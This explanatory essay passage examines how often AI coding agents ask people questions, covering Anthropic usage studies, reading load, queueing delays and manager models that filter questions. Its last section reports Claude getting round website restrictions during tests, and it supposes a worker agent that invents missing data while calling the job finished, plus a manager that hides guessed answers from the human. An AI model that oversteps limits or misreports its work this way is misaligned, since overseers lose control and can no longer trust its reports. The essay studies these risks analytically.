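Anthropic takes the fact that Claude asks more often on complex tasks as a sign that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. The evidence for this is weak, since an agent that asked at random every few dozen actions would also ask more often on longer jobs. Anthropic also warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. Product features, such as a mode in which Claude plans before it acts, may also affect how often it asks.

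A company could check whether an agent's questions were needed by having the agent write down its best guess before asking, then comparing the guess with the answer. If the guesses were right nine times in ten, the agent could have skipped most of the questions, unless acting on the wrong guesses would have done serious harm. The measured rate of wrong guesses could also replace the assumed rate in the earlier calculation. Neither of Anthropic's studies of Claude Code reports such a comparison.

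### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified them by who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

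That leaves about 30% of the planning decisions to Claude. The thirty-day loan period could be counted among them, if the model that read the session identified it as a decision. The study doesn't show how many of Claude's planning decisions the users would have made differently.

Each prompt led to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average. When Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per prompt, twice as many as when the user made most of the execution decisions. An agent that chooses the plan therefore tends to do more before anyone responds, so if it guesses wrong, more work depends on that guess by the time a person can object.

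The person's knowledge seems to matter as well. Anthropic could verify success, for example through passing tests, in 15% of sessions with novices and 28% to 33% of sessions with people who had at least intermediate knowledge. When a session ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. "Expert" here means someone who knows the task, so the volunteer might count as one on lending rules even if she can't program.

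This fits ReqClarifyBench, where questions to a precise expert clarified far more than questions to a vague user. But the model that rated people's expertise based its ratings partly on whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them, so a user may have looked more expert because the session went well.

Both studies cover one company's coding product and rely on labels from that company's own model. Anthropic checked some labels against automatic records, and more than 90% of the sessions labelled as changing code did contain code changes. Labels for why someone interrupted are much harder to check. The newer study also leaves out sessions that run without a person present, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity. These sessions probably include many of the longest runs.

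### More output than anyone can read

When many agents are working, even a good question can be hard to answer in time. In a 2025 survey, Anthropic found that most of its employees thought they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work to Claude. A year later they were running far more agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour employees worked.

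An agent hour isn't equivalent to an employee hour, so this doesn't mean that agents did six times as much work. According to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, the researchers included subagents' time, left out waits of more than 30 minutes, and assumed that every employee worked 40 hours a week. In Anthropic's research departments, the ratio was 19 to one.

The study also estimates how long an employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the results by department:

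| Department | Hours to read one week of agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

A week has only 168 hours. The estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, so 424 hours comes to about 6.4 million words. The numbers only roughly indicate scale, because nobody needs to read all of that and people probably read code more slowly than prose. But an engineer at Anthropic can't notice everything the agents mention in passing. If the calendar worker described its clean-up job in one line of a log, that line could easily go unread.

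*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that waiting for human input took up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. This probably includes agents that had finished a job and were waiting for the next one, so it doesn't measure unanswered questions. Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent may cost very little compared with the person it's waiting for.

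Employees have responded by putting more effort into managing agents. The share of their Claude sessions spent on this "meta-work", such as reviewing agents' output or building dashboards to monitor them, rose from 10% to 22%. These figures are approximate because a model estimated them from 2,000 one-line summaries of chats, and they are shares of sessions, not of hours.

Like the builders in their reports, Anthropic sells the way of working it describes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) says that researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the study's motives and framing ahead of the company's expected stock listing. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because Anthropic hasn't released the data. But Cramer described the same shortage of attention at Sentry, which doesn't make the models.

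### Why one more question can be expensive

In the earlier calculation, asking the volunteer a question took five minutes of her time. That estimate works for one agent. If twelve agents each asked one five-minute question an hour, answering them would take the whole hour, and every further question would delay an answer to another agent.

Delays become serious well before that point. Suppose questions arrive at random and take five minutes each on average, with some variation. If answering them takes up a share ρ of her time, the standard formula for a simple queue gives an average wait of

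5 × ρ / (1 − ρ) minutes

before she gets to a new question. When questions take up half her time, the wait is five minutes. At 80% it is 20 minutes, and at 95% it is 95 minutes. A real queue would be somewhat shorter, because an agent that stops to wait doesn't ask anything else in the meantime.

An agent that pauses for 95 minutes to wait for an answer loses only time, but one that keeps working on its guess may get the answer too late to be much use. In the timing experiments, this was true of missing goals in some tasks. Asking more questions can therefore make all of them less useful, including the important ones.

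Agents are also bad at telling people which questions are urgent. Hochstein quotes an Anthropic engineer who compares them to children who ask for help with the same level of concern whether they want a juice box opened or have a bleeding finger. The agents have little information about what else the engineer is dealing with, so they can't judge whether their request should come first.

### What a manager that filters questions could save or hide

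A manager model could do some of this sorting, and someone at Anthropic has already built an agent that triages requests from other agents. On the booking site, the manager could rank questions by how much work an answer would save per minute of the volunteer's attention. With the earlier numbers, it would ask about the loan period first and hold the question about the header colour until she is answering other questions anyway.

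A manager can also answer some questions itself. Suppose the team produces 20 questions in a day, which would take her 100 minutes to answer. The manager finds the answers to 12 of them in her request or the project's files, drops three duplicates and sends her the remaining five, which take her 25 minutes.

But suppose one of those twelve answers wasn't in the files, and the manager gave the worker a plausible guess, that loans last thirty days. Correcting such a guess takes her 20 minutes on average, so the filter still saves her 55 minutes that day. The larger problem is that she doesn't know the question came up. The worker has what looks like an official answer and the manager has closed the question, so she may not find out until a member keeps a drill for a month.

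The calculation changes if the question was whether the clean-up job may delete old loans. A wrong answer could destroy records that nobody can restore, and saving 75 minutes wouldn't make up for that. Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In the February study, Anthropic estimated that they made up 0.8% of the tool calls in its customers' data. A rule that always sends questions about such actions to a human might therefore add few interruptions, provided the manager recognizes them.

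The manager could keep a list of the questions it answered itself and where each answer came from. The volunteer could read an entry such as "loan period: thirty days, manager's assumption" in a few seconds and correct it if necessary. None of these studies measured what a filtering manager held back, or how often its answers were wrong.

### When agents don't ask

Usage records can show how often an agent stopped, but not how often it kept going when it should have stopped. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes some cases where Claude took actions on real websites that it shouldn't have taken. In several kinds of case, it worked around a restriction that could have been a reason to stop and ask.

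Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

In the Claude Code records, 12% of Claude's stops were requests for missing credentials or access, so it often asks when something blocks it. The October report gives examples but no rate, and without one we can't tell how often Claude asks and how often it looks for a way around the block. The setting may also matter, because automated tests may have nobody to answer questions, and an agent that has learned to finish them without help may behave the same way when a person is available.

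An agent might also keep working and leave the obstacle out of its report, which a count of stops and interruptions would miss. For a team with a manager, this could be worse than a needless question. A worker that can't find the library's list of tools might fill the catalogue with invented ones and report that the page is finished. The manager then has no question to pass on to the volunteer, who has no reason to look for the missing file. It may help to tell every worker in its brief to list whatever it couldn't find, open or finish.
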